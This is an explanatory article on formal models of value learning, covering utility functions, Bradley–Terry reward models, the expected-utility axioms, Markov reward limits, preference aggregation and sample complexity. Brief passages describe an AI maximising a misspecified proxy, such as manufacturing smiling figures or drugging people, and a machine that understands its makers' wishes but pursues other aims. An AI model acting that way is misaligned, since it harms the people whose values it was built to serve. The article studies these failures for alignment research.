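# Value learning as function approximation: formal models and what they assume about human preferences

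## What does it mean to learn human values as a function?

Value learning is the attempt to build machines that learn what people value from data, instead of following a list of values written by a programmer. Most formal models treat a person's values as an unknown function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing the person might care about, with higher numbers for better things. The machine estimates this function from examples, much as an agronomist uses past harvests to estimate how crop yield depends on rainfall. The general task is called function approximation. Researchers disagree about how well it suits values, and much of the disagreement is about assumptions the models make before any data come in.

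### Why researchers turned to learning

Hand-written goals tend to go wrong when a capable machine pursues them. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, discusses a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train a simple system to recognise happiness in faces, voices and posture, then build a far more intelligent one that produces as much recognised happiness as it can. Soares points out that the machine would score highest by manufacturing vast numbers of animatronic figures that set off the recogniser, a problem Hibbard later accepted. If the programmer adds that the emotions must come from real humans, drugging people becomes a good plan. If the programmer then bans drugs, the next plan is to stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains directly. Each patch rules out one plan, but the machine still maximises the same count. Soares argues that the goal leaves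 out dimensions that matter, such as whether the smiling object has any moral worth. These dimensions are easy to forget because nearly every smiling object so far has been a human of ordinary size.

Soares proposes that machines learn values from examples, as they learn to recognise cats. Writing down a rule that identifies cats in a video is hopeless or close to it, but engineers can train a system to recognise them. Similarly, people would give a value learner examples of better and worse outcomes, and it would extend the pattern to new ones. Dewey (2011) had proposed a learner of this general kind four years earlier in *Learning What to Value*.

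The boldest version is ambitious value learning, which Shah (2018) describes in *What is ambitious value learning?* as learning an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about from their behaviour, and then having an AI system maximise it. It is ambitious because a machine that learned the purpose of a person's decisions could do better than that person, while one that only copied the decisions could at best match the person. To ask whether this is possible even in principle, Shah assumes the learner has unlimited computing power and data, including the ability to place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories, and watch what they do. Shah told readers that the plan was difficult and probably the wrong aim.

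One of those readers raised an objection that is hard to answer. Even if we replace "here is what we value" with "learn what we value from these data", somebody still has to specify which part of the world is the human, what to do where the human is inconsistent, and how to infer goals from actions (or brain states). The data do not determine these choices, and a programmer can get them wrong just as Hibbard got happiness wrong.

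### The parts of the template

Formal models of value learning follow the standard setup of learning theory, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) restate in *Alignment via Generalization*. The setup consists of a hypothesis class (the set of functions the learner searches), a space of examples, a probability distribution from which the examples are drawn, and a loss function that scores errors. The learner looks for the hypothesis with the lowest expected loss, using only a sample of examples. Value learning models add a claim about the world, which is that a target function representing the person's values underlies the data.

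The target function needs a domain, the set of things to be valued, and the choice of domain can affect whether the function captures what people prefer. Philosophers usually take preferences to be about states of affairs, while economists often use bundles of goods, written as lists of quantities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone whose preference between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks depends on whether they want to keep warm or build a shelter. A function defined on goods alone may therefore have no correct way to rank the two.

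The person has a preference relation on this domain. For any two options, it records whether the person ranks the first at least as high as the second. A utility function turns this ranking into numbers, with higher numbers for preferred options. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, so a utility function can assign the cities 3, 2 and 1 respectively. The numbers 100, 2 and 1 would work equally well, because the ranking doesn't show how strongly the person prefers one city to another.

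Models of decisions made over time usually have a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state, and a policy, which gives the agent's action (or the probability of each action) in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) shows how chatbot training fits this scheme. The user's prompt is the state, the reply is the action, and the reward function scores replies.

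This process counts as learning, rather than record-keeping, only if the learner generalises, meaning that it performs well on examples it has not seen. Soares retells a parable about a classifier trained to spot tanks hidden among trees. It did very well, even on photographs its makers had held back for testing. But they had photographed the empty woods on a sunny day and the tanks on a cloudy one, and the classifier had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

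### A worked example: choosing holidays

Suppose Marta chooses between holidays, and a machine records two facts about each one: its price in hundreds of euros, $p$, and its quietness on a scale from 0 to 10, $q$. The domain is the set of all such pairs. Let Marta's target function be

$$u(p,q) = -1\cdot p + 0.5\cdot q,$$

so that a hundred euros matters to her as much as two points of quietness. The machine does not know this. Its hypothesis class contains every function of the form $-a\,p + b\,q$, and its task is to find the two weights.

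| Holiday | Price | Quietness | Marta's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| City flat | 4 | 2 | −3 |
| Lake cabin | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| Hill villa | 9 | 10 | −4 |
| Campsite | 2 | 5 | 0.5 |

The data are Marta's choices between pairs of holidays. She does not always pick the one she values more, so the machine needs a model of her slips. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ depends only on the gap in utility:

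$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(x)-u(y))}}.$$

For two options, this is the same as Boltzmann-rational choice, which makes worse mistakes rarer. The cabin scores one unit higher than the flat, so Marta picks the cabin over the flat about 73% of the time. The villa scores two units lower than the cabin, so she picks the villa over the cabin about 12% of the time.

If the machine observes a hundred choices of each kind with exactly those frequencies, it can invert the formula to turn each frequency into a utility gap, which gives one equation in the unknown weights. The cabin costs 2 more than the flat and is 6 points quieter; the villa costs 3 more than the cabin and is 2 points quieter.

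$$-2a + 6b = \ln\tfrac{73}{27} \approx 0.99, \qquad -3a + 2b = \ln\tfrac{12}{88} \approx -1.99$$

The solution, to two decimals, is $a = 1.00$ and $b = 0.50$. The machine has found Marta's weights.

Real data contain many different pairs, and no weights fit them all exactly, so fitting them requires a measure of error. For each choice, the standard measure, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gave to what the person actually did. On the choices between cabin and flat, the average loss is 0.58 with the fitted weights. A learner that ignored price ($a=0$, $b=0.5$) would give the cabin far too high a probability, and its average loss would be 0.86. Liu and colleagues explain that minimising this loss is logistic regression on the differences between options. The same calculation trains reward models for chatbots, with the two features replaced by thousands of numbers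 from inside a neural network.

The machine can now generalise to options Marta has never been offered. The weights give the campsite a score of 0.5 and predict that she would choose it over the cabin 92% of the time. The score means nothing on its own, because adding ten to every utility would leave all the predictions unchanged. Comparisons reveal only differences in utility, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes a reward model as a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device".

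### What the example took for granted

The machine recovered Marta's weights so cleanly because the set-up had ruled out nearly everything that could go wrong. If Marta has a bad back and cannot sleep in a tent, the 92% for the campsite is badly off. Two hundred choices between flats, cabins and villas could not have revealed the error, because the function's inputs don't include beds. This is the same omission as Hibbard's, but in the features of a learned function.

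The weighted sum is an assumption too. It implies that an extra hundred euros matters equally whether the holiday costs two hundred or two thousand, and that enough quiet can make up for any price. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) is unusually explicit about its assumptions: the value of a journey is the sum of the values of its steps, a person combines different values by a positive weighted sum, and an artificial agent that maximises the result can reproduce human choices. In the paper's running example, a driver cares twice as much about time as about fuel. The city route costs 1.8 in time and 2.0 in fuel, and the motorway costs 2.1 and 1.2, which gives totals of −5.6 and −5.4. The motorway scores higher even though it is slower and time has the larger weight. A driver who refused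 on principle to trade time for fuel would not fit the model. The paper also warns that the weights depend on units. If the machine recorded Marta's prices in single euros rather than hundreds, her price weight would drop from 1 to 0.01, although she would care about money exactly as much as before.

The weighted sum rests on a more general premise, realisability, which is that the target function lies in the hypothesis class. Suppose Marta likes quiet only up to a score of six and finds anything beyond that dull. If every holiday in the data scores six or less, a straight line fits her choices perfectly, and the machine will then recommend the villa for its silence. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove a general result for learners that fit a Bradley–Terry model. If some function in the class reproduces the person's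 choice probabilities, the best fit recovers those probabilities for the pairs that occur in the data. If none does, the best fit is the function whose predictions come closest on average across those pairs. Two learners who offered Marta different holidays could therefore learn different values for her, however much data each had.

The premise can be about a person's values or about their behavior. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) separates the assumption that the person's reward function belongs to a known class from the assumption that their policy does. For Marta, the first assumption would be that her values are a weighted sum. The second would be that she follows one of a few known booking habits, such as taking the cheapest place that scores at least six, with no assumption about her values.

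The example also treated Marta's mistakes as random. If she overpays for noisy rooms because the booking site hides complaints about noise, the machine will conclude that she does not mind noise much. To separate her values from her mistakes, the machine needs a model of the planner, which maps what she values to what she does. It may not be able to learn that model from her choices alone. The example also assumed that her tastes did not change between the first choice and the last.

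The holiday example involves only Marta, but training data for real systems come from many people, and fitting their pooled choices still returns one set of weights. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that these weights reflect a rule for combining people, imposed by the sampling scheme and the loss function without anybody having chosen it, rather than a neutral "human preference". Even for one person, choices may not be the right thing to fit. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values as possible aims for an AI system. The holiday learner approximates revealed preferences. If Marta wishes she were the sort of person who spent less on holidays, the learner will not detect that wish.

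### Three separate claims

Discussions of value learning often conflate three claims, none of which implies the next: that a function can represent human values, that a machine can learn this function, and that a machine that learns it will act well.

The claim about representation is the easiest to establish. According to a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on decision theory, a utility function can represent a person's preferences over a finite set of options exactly when those preferences are complete (the person can compare any two options) and transitive (if they rank B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, they rank C at least as high as A). Shah argued similarly, in response to readers who doubted that humans have a true utility function, that if there is any ordering of all possible courses of action, some utility function makes the best one optimal. One reader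 replied that making such an ordering would involve hard judgement calls, with no clear standard for what counts as a mistake. In any case, the theorem guarantees very little, because the function may be only a table with one entry per option. A table of Marta's utilities for a thousand holidays doesn't give her utility for a holiday outside the table.

Learning a person's values therefore requires some pattern that carries over from the observed cases to the rest. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls finding this pattern the value generalization problem. For example, most people value not having a scorpion in their bedroom but have never had the chance to show it. A machine's model of a person's values may be right about every outcome the person has reacted to and still be wrong about others. Such errors matter more as machines become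 more capable. Software that picks songs only needs to be right about songs, but a system that can bring about unprecedented events needs to be right about how people would value them. De Font-Reaulx thinks the problem can be solved because people value many things as means to others, which lets an observer infer one value from another.

Knowing what people value does not by itself motivate a machine to act on those values. Soares compares this to how people understand that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but do not conclude that they should stop using contraceptives. A machine could likewise accurately model what its makers wanted and pursue something else, unless they had built it to act on that model.

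A machine that acts on what it has learned may still act badly, because low average error is compatible with terrible decisions. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe two self-driving systems that learned by predicting what human drivers do. System A is slightly better at predicting how drivers position themselves on wide roads, and system B is better at rare hazards. Because hazards barely affect the average, A gets the better score even though it is catastrophically worse to ride in. Learning theory's guarantees hold for the loss and distribution that the designers picked, which may not match what people care about. Marta's machine has the same weakness. Its weights fit all her choices, but if it may search every place to stay on earth, the highest score it can find is 5, for somewhere free and perfectly silent, so it may well book her an unheated hut in January.

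## What must preferences be like for a target function to exist?

The example assumed that Marta had a target function, but whether a real person has one depends on their preferences. For a finite list of options, complete and transitive preferences are enough, though the resulting function only ranks the options. The outcomes of a machine's actions are usually uncertain, so it has to weigh a likely small benefit against an unlikely large one, which requires numbers it can average.

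### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when such numbers exist. Their theorem is about preferences between lotteries, which yield different outcomes with known probabilities. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) restates the theorem's four conditions, or axioms, which amount to the following.

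| Axiom | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, the person ranks one at least as high as the other | Having no view about a pair |
| Transitivity | If A ranks at least as high as B, and B as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C | Preferences that run in a circle |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B | Priorities so absolute that no odds could outweigh them |
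| Independence | If A ranks above B, a chance of A ranks above the same chance of B, whatever fills the remaining probability | Reversing a preference because of an outcome that is equally likely either way |

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function whose probability-weighted average ranks every lottery as the person does. The function is unique except for its unit and zero point, which are arbitrary, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

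Continuity makes the utilities measurable. We can set the campsite's utility to 1 and the villa's to 0, and ask Marta what chance of the campsite (with the villa as the alternative) would be exactly as good to her as the cabin for certain. If she maximises the expected value of the function in the holiday example, she will answer 44%, so the cabin's utility is 0.44. The same question about the flat gives 0.22. Each new utility is the old one plus 4, divided by 4.5. Unlike her ranking, these utilities show that the step from cabin to campsite matters two and a half times as much to her as the step from flat to cabin.

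Goals that plenty of engineers would set can violate independence. Bowling and colleagues show this for goals of the form "get as much of one thing as possible, provided that the average of another stays above a limit". Suppose a bus company wants speed, provided that its average safety score is at least zero. Route A scores 1 for speed and 0 for safety, route B scores 3 and −1, and route C scores 0 and 2. The company prefers A to B, because B breaks the rule. Now suppose a coin toss each morning sends the bus down route C half the time. Mixing A with C gives averages of 0.5 and 1, while mixing B with C gives 1.5 and 0.5. Both mixtures obey the rule and B's is faster, so the company now prefers the one with B in it. No utility function has an expected value that ranks the routes and mixtures this way.

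Psychologists, most famously Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, have documented many ways people violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that the axioms are about goals, and that a person can have a coherent goal and still pursue it badly. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it helps value learning less, because value learning has to infer the goal from the person's behaviour.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

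Suppose Marta prefers the cabin to the villa, the villa to the flat, and the flat to the cabin. A utility function would have to satisfy

$$u(\text{cabin}) > u(\text{villa}) > u(\text{flat}) > u(\text{cabin}),$$

which makes the cabin's utility greater than itself. No amount of data or computing power will find such a function.

A learner that fits the Bradley–Terry model will still return a utility function. If Marta makes each of these choices every time, each holiday wins one of its two comparisons, and the best fit gives all three the same utility. The model then assigns a 50% probability to each option in every comparison, even though Marta always chooses the same way. The fact that training produces a utility function is therefore no evidence that one exists that represents her preferences.

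### Rewards that add up over time

Reinforcement learning needs more than the four axioms. It usually relies on what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the reward hypothesis, that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a reward, a single number the agent receives at each step. In most models the reward is also Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state and action.

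Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks have no such reward. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the ones that take a different action in each state. For a household version, suppose someone wants a robot cook to serve fish on one day of the weekend and pasta on the other, in either order. Let $f_1$ and $p_1$ be the rewards for fish and pasta on Saturday, and $f_2$ and $p_2$ the rewards on Sunday. Both varied menus have to beat both repetitive ones, so

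$$f_1 + p_2 > f_1 + f_2 \quad \text{and} \quad p_1 + f_2 > p_1 + p_2.$$

The first inequality requires $p_2 > f_2$ and the second requires $f_2 > p_2$, so no rewards can satisfy both. The preference itself is sound, since a utility function over whole weekends can represent it, with 1 for a varied menu and 0 for a repetitive one. The contradiction comes from splitting that utility into daily amounts.

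Such cases also arise without being deliberately constructed. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small artificial environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a reward for a given task and environment or determines that none exists.

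The cook's problem disappears if its state includes what it served on Saturday. More generally, Bowling and colleagues show that the four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on the agent's entire history, because we can reward each event by the utility it adds. But computing that reward requires remembering the whole history, and a learner would have to estimate a function of whole histories. They prove that for a Markov reward, preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom. Putting the same event before two possible futures may weaken the person's preference between them, by a factor that depends only on the event, but must never reverse it. The diner's preferences violate this axiom because fish on Saturday makes pasta better on Sunday, while pasta on Saturday makes it worse.

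Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, identify three broad families of goals that mostly cannot become a single Markov reward:

- An agent may have several objectives. One reward can reproduce its ranking of policies only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the objectives. This excludes strict priorities, such as safety first and speed only to break ties, as well as the goal of doing as well as possible on whichever objective is going worst.
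- An agent may be averse to risk, and prefer a certain total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists model this with a utility function that rises ever more slowly as the total grows. Skalse and Abate prove that no second Markov reward adds up to such a function of the first one's total across all possible histories, at least when the discount factor (the weight on each step relative to the one before) is 0.5 or more.
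- A goal may concern what is possible, as in "always be able to return to the start". In one known environment, a designer can list the states from which return is possible and reward the agent accordingly. No single reward works in every environment.

Skalse and Abate's test is strict because the reward has to rank all policies correctly. If it only had to rank one chosen policy highest, a Markov reward could do so for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. They defend the strict test by arguing that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the order of the others matters. They conclude that many reward-learning algorithms, which fit a single Markov reward to people's judgements, search a class of functions that does not contain the right one.

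Even an agent that maximizes a plain weighted sum of objectives can fail to follow its own plans if the objectives discount the future at different rates. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example in which a day of play is worth 0.5 and loses half its value with each day of delay, while a day of work is worth 0.3 and loses a tenth. Working every day has a total value of 3.00 and playing every day has 1.00, but playing today and working every day after that has 3.20. So the agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. The next day the totals are the same, so it plays again, and it ends up playing every day, for a total of 1.00. Pitis proves that no general method of combining objectives with different discount rates can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, be indifferent whenever every objective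 is indifferent, and produce plans that the agent will keep to. Adding memory again solves the problem, and one extra parameter per objective is enough.

### What the Bradley–Terry model adds

The models that score chatbot replies make a further assumption about how preferences show up in choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) explain in *Distributional Preference Learning* that developers usually fit the Bradley–Terry model, the formula from the holiday example. It requires the odds to multiply along a chain of comparisons. If Marta picks the cabin over the flat with odds of 2.7 to 1, and the flat over the villa with the same odds, she must pick the cabin over the villa with odds of 7.4 to 1. If she picks it with odds of 3 to 1 instead, no utility function fits her choices under this model, even though her ranking is consistent.

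The formula also makes the chance of a slip depend only on the gap in utility, however easy the comparison is. If Marta can choose between the cabin and an identical cabin for ten euros less, the gap is 0.1, so the model predicts that she takes the cheaper one 52% of the time. She would actually take it almost always. A learner that saw many such choices would greatly overestimate how much she cares about ten euros.

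Because the model infers strength of preference from how often people mistakenly choose the option they like less, its scale need not match the one von Neumann and Morgenstern derived from gambles. Someone may rarely pick the wrong option and yet care little which they get. Developers nevertheless train chatbots to maximise the average of the learned score, as if it had come from gambles. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, describes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as giving designers licence to build such functions, and lists reasons to doubt that it covers this use. For example, the way a screen displays the options affects people's answers, and their preferences may shift as they label more examples, although the model treats the answers as independent.

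Finally, the formula contains a single utility function, whoever is answering. Any difference between two people counts as noise.

### When neither option is better

Failures of completeness are harder to spot, because a person with no view can still make a choice. Suppose Marta hears of a room in Lisbon for 300 euros, with a quietness score of 2. Her function gives it −2, the same as the cabin, so she should be indifferent. But she finds the two hard to compare and can't say that either is better. Then the landlord takes 20 euros off. She prefers the discounted room to the same room at full price, so if the full-price room were exactly as good as the cabin, the discounted room would be better than the cabin. But she still can't say that it is. The full-price room therefore seems to be neither better than the cabin, nor worse, nor equally good.

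Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and they disagree about what explains cases like Marta's. She may not know which holiday she prefers, or "better holiday" may be a vague phrase. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks there is a fourth relation, parity. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) defines parity as holding between values that are comparable in significance although none is better than, worse than or equal to another. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang gives the example of two desserts that differ in quality without either being better, and argues that tossing a coin between them does not seem right. On this view, two values need not be greater, smaller or equal, as two lengths must be. Ignorance looks like a poor explanation for the desserts, since nobody is better placed than the eater to know which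 one they are enjoying more, but it is more plausible for holidays Marta has never taken.

If Marta is merely ignorant, a target function exists and more evidence may reveal it. If the options are on a par, no such function exists, because one number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another. A Bradley–Terry learner treats parity as equality. If Marta chooses between cabin and room by whim, she will pick each about half the time, both before and after the discount. The learner must then assign the same value to the cabin, the room and the cheaper room, which contradicts the fact that she always prefers the cheaper room to the full-price one.

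One reply is to keep utility functions but use several at once. Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without the completeness axiom in 1962, and later economists showed that a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences. The person prefers $x$ to $y$ exactly when every function in the set does. Suppose Marta's set contains every function of the form

$$u(p,q) = -p + b\,q, \qquad 0.4 \le b \le 0.6.$$

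The cabin's utility minus the room's is $-3 + 6b$, which runs from −0.6 to 0.6. Some functions therefore rank the cabin higher and others the room, so Marta has no preference. The same is true with the 20-euro discount on the room, when the range is −0.8 to 0.4, although every function ranks the discounted room above the full-price one. With a 100-euro discount, the range is −1.6 to −0.4, and every function ranks the room above the cabin. The set of functions exactly reproduces this pattern of preferences, which no single function could do.

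The target of learning is then the whole range from 0.4 to 0.6. Ordinary uncertainty about $b$ would shrink towards a point as data came in, but a learner that narrowed this range to 0.5 would be making a mistake. The learner can avoid this mistake only if the data include the answer "I can't say", because forced choices make incomparability look like indifference.

The machine also needs a rule for acting when the functions disagree. It can discard any option that is worse than another on every function, but several will usually remain. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to the closely related proposal of keeping a Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option beats on every objective. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that liberty, equality, mercy and other values have no common measure. On this reading, there are no right weights to find, and no weighting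 resolves every conflict without sacrificing something that matters. This doesn't refute the mathematics of sets, which was never meant to pick out a single option, but it means that somebody still has to choose among the remaining options, and the learned functions don't determine that choice.

### One function for many people

Even if every person has a utility function, a group may not. Suppose Marta is going on holiday with two friends, Ben and Chloe.

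| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | Cabin | Flat | Villa |
| Ben | Flat | Villa | Cabin |
| Chloe | Villa | Cabin | Flat |

Marta and Chloe prefer the cabin to the flat, Marta and Ben prefer the flat to the villa, and Ben and Chloe prefer the villa to the cabin. Each vote is two to one, and the majority's preferences form a cycle. Marta's own preferences could also form a cycle if she compared the holidays in pairs and chose whichever was better on two out of three criteria.

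The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible collection of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, ranking each pair only by how people rank that pair, and letting no one person's preferences always decide the result. Since a reward model returns a complete and transitive ranking, it must violate at least one of the other conditions.

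Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that when hidden context is present, a Bradley–Terry learner given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs ranks the options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option wins against the others. The name comes from a voting rule that works in essentially the same way. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training can amount to a voting rule even when the designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences.

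Suppose five annotators compare three replies from a chatbot. Three rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by three votes to two, so its average win rate is 60%. B loses to A but beats C unanimously, so its average is 70% and the reward model scores it highest. If the developers had left out C, the model would have scored A highest. The values attributed to the group therefore depend on which replies the developers included. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that scoring replies by average win rate also rewards lying. If the three who like A best pretend to prefer C to B, B's win rate drops to 40% and A wins.

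Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from a mention of the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it adds 1.2 units on average, but four in five comparisons favour omitting it, so the model learns to leave it out. If the poorer students gained only 2 units, mentioning the grant would be a net loss, but the data would be the same. This is the idea behind another of their theorems, that no algorithm can always recover the average utility from comparisons alone, however many there are. But if the differences between people are random in the same way for every option, the Borda count ranks the options by average utility.

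Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on a public data set in which some annotators had picked the more helpful of two replies and others the less harmful. They trained reward models on this data, then had them score pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher 4% of the time, compared with 25% for one trained on both kinds of data. As a remedy, they had a model estimate a distribution of scores for each answer and judged the answer by the low end. This cut the rate to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The distribution shows where people (or instructions) disagree, but judging by the low end is the designers' choice, and it favours whoever objects most.

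### Learning each value separately

Some models from 2026 try to keep the disagreements visible by splitting the target function into two parts. In the model of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, the machine first learns a function for each named value, such as efficiency or sustainability, that measures how well a course of action serves that value. It then learns an aggregation function for each person, which combines these scores into an overall one. Two drivers can agree about which route is more sustainable and still choose differently because they weight sustainability differently.

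The scheme assumes that people mean roughly the same thing by each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that they may not. For example, fairness at work can mean a balance of give and take or an equal share of the workload. They think agreement is realistic in some fields, such as medicine. The scheme needs this agreement because weights are comparable between people only if the things weighted are the same. Using weights also reintroduces the restriction that Skalse and Abate identified, so the model cannot represent a person who puts safety strictly before speed.

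*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to whole societies. Its algorithm learns the shared value functions while sorting people into clusters, each with its own weights and policy. It fits the value functions and weights with the Bradley–Terry model, and trains the policies by reinforcement learning on the learned rewards. In a simulated fire, 15 artificial firefighters weighed professionalism against saving lives above all else, and the learned value functions matched their judgements on about 95% of comparisons. In a driving simulation with 28 agents and three values, the match was 88% or 89% for achievement and safety but only 75% for comfort.

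Clustering avoids some of the damage that pooling does, since a minority with unusual weights can keep its own function. But the simulations could not test the assumption of shared meaning, because all the agents had the same value functions and differed only in their weights. If half of a real fire brigade took professionalism to mean following orders and the other half to mean using their own judgement, the algorithm would still learn a single function for professionalism from their pooled answers, and the problem of the Borda count would recur within that one value.

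## How many examples does it take to learn a utility function?

Even when a target function exists, a learner gets only a limited sample of the choices that follow from it. In the holiday example, the machine had two hundred choices with exactly the right frequencies, and only two weights to find. Learning theory deals with how large a sample must be before a function that fits it will also predict new choices. That size depends mostly on how varied the functions in the hypothesis class are.

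### Probably approximately correct learning

The standard framework for this question is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Basu and Echenique (2020) adapt it to preferences in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*. An unknown probability distribution produces pairs of options, the person picks one from each pair, and the learner proposes a preference relation. The proposal's error is the probability that it disagrees with the person about a new pair from the same distribution. A class of preferences is learnable if, for any error ε and any failure probability δ, some number of examples brings the error to at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The same number has to work for every preference in the class and every distribution.

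Suppose Marta never slips, and always picks the holiday with the higher utility. Only the ratio of her two weights then affects her choices, so we can fix the price weight at 1. Let the learner consider 1,024 possible quietness weights, from 0.00 to 10.23 in steps of 0.01. Call a weight bad if it mispredicts more than 1% of pairs. A bad weight matches one random choice of Marta's with probability below 0.99, and matches $m$ of them with probability below $0.99^m$. Since there are at most 1,024 bad weights, the chance that any of them survives is below $1024 \times 0.99^m$. For a class of $N$ functions, the same reasoning shows that it is enough to have

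$$m \ge \frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With δ at 5%, this comes to 993 choices. After that many, any weight that fits all of them is probably good enough, even if it isn't exactly 0.50. The number of choices needed grows with the logarithm of $N$, so doubling the number of weights adds only 69 choices.

### Classes with infinitely many functions

The counting argument fails if the quietness weight $b$ can be any positive number, but most of those numbers give identical predictions on any particular sample. Marta prefers the cabin to the flat if $b$ is above 1/3, and the villa to the cabin if it is above 1.5. No value of $b$ makes her prefer both the flat and the villa to the cabin, so only three of the four conceivable pairs of answers are possible. The same is true of any two comparisons (leaving ties aside), because each one shows only which side of some threshold $b$ is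 on.

A class shatters a set of comparisons if it can fit every possible pattern of answers to them. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. It is 1 for Marta's class, infinite though the class is. A class is PAC-learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, as Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved in 1989. Chase and Prasad (2018), in *Learning Time Dependent Choice*, quote the best possible sample size for a class of VC dimension $d$, which up to a constant factor is

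$$\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The class of all complete and transitive preferences has infinite VC dimension. Basu and Echenique prove this in one line by noting that if no option appears in more than one pair, no set of answers can be inconsistent. We could ask Marta about a thousand pairs of holidays, with no holiday repeated, and some transitive ranking would fit whatever she replied. Knowing that she prefers cheaper and quieter holidays wouldn't help either if every quieter holiday on the list also cost more. So the consistency that guarantees a utility function is far too weak to make that function learnable.

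VC dimension applies to yes-or-no answers. For functions whose values are numbers, the usual counterpart is the fat-shattering dimension. Bartlett and Long (2023), in *Prediction, Learning, Uniform Convergence, and Scale-sensitive Dimensions*, credit it to Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire. A class of functions fat-shatters a set of points at margin γ if each point can be assigned a reference level so that, for every pattern of "above" and "below", some function in the class is at least γ above or below the levels as the pattern requires. The dimension at margin γ is the size of the largest set the class fat-shatters at that margin.

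For example, suppose Marta rates quietness from 0 to 10, and the value she gets from it is an unknown curve that rises or falls by at most one unit per point of quietness. Moving from one unit above a level to one unit below it takes at least two points of quietness, so at a margin of 1 these curves can fat-shatter the six ratings 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, but no set of seven. At a margin of 0.1, the fat-shattering dimension is 51. With no limit on steepness, it is infinite at every margin.

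### Predicting what a shopper will buy

Economists have long studied a version of this problem in which a shopper faces new prices and a new budget each day and buys the best bundle of goods they can afford. In 2006 Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra asked when an observer can predict later purchases from past ones. Summarising the answer in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2018) explain that the class of all monotone utility functions, under which more of a good never makes the shopper worse off, has infinite fat-shattering dimension. Without further restrictions, then, no algorithm, however long it runs, can give a useful guarantee from a finite sample that holds for every distribution of prices and budgets.

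Assuming diminishing returns does not help. Sydney Afriat proved in the 1960s that if any monotone utility function fits a finite record of purchases, then so does one with diminishing returns, made of flat pieces. His proof shows how to construct this function, but Zadimoghaddam and Roth point out that its description is as long as the record itself, so it tends to fit past purchases without predicting future ones.

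Beigman and Vohra also showed that a finite sample is enough if the utility functions satisfy a bounded-jump condition, which makes the fat-shattering dimension finite. Limiting the steepness of Marta's quietness curve had a similar effect. The negative result concerns only the hardest shopper in the class, facing the hardest distribution, so most shoppers may still be predictable.

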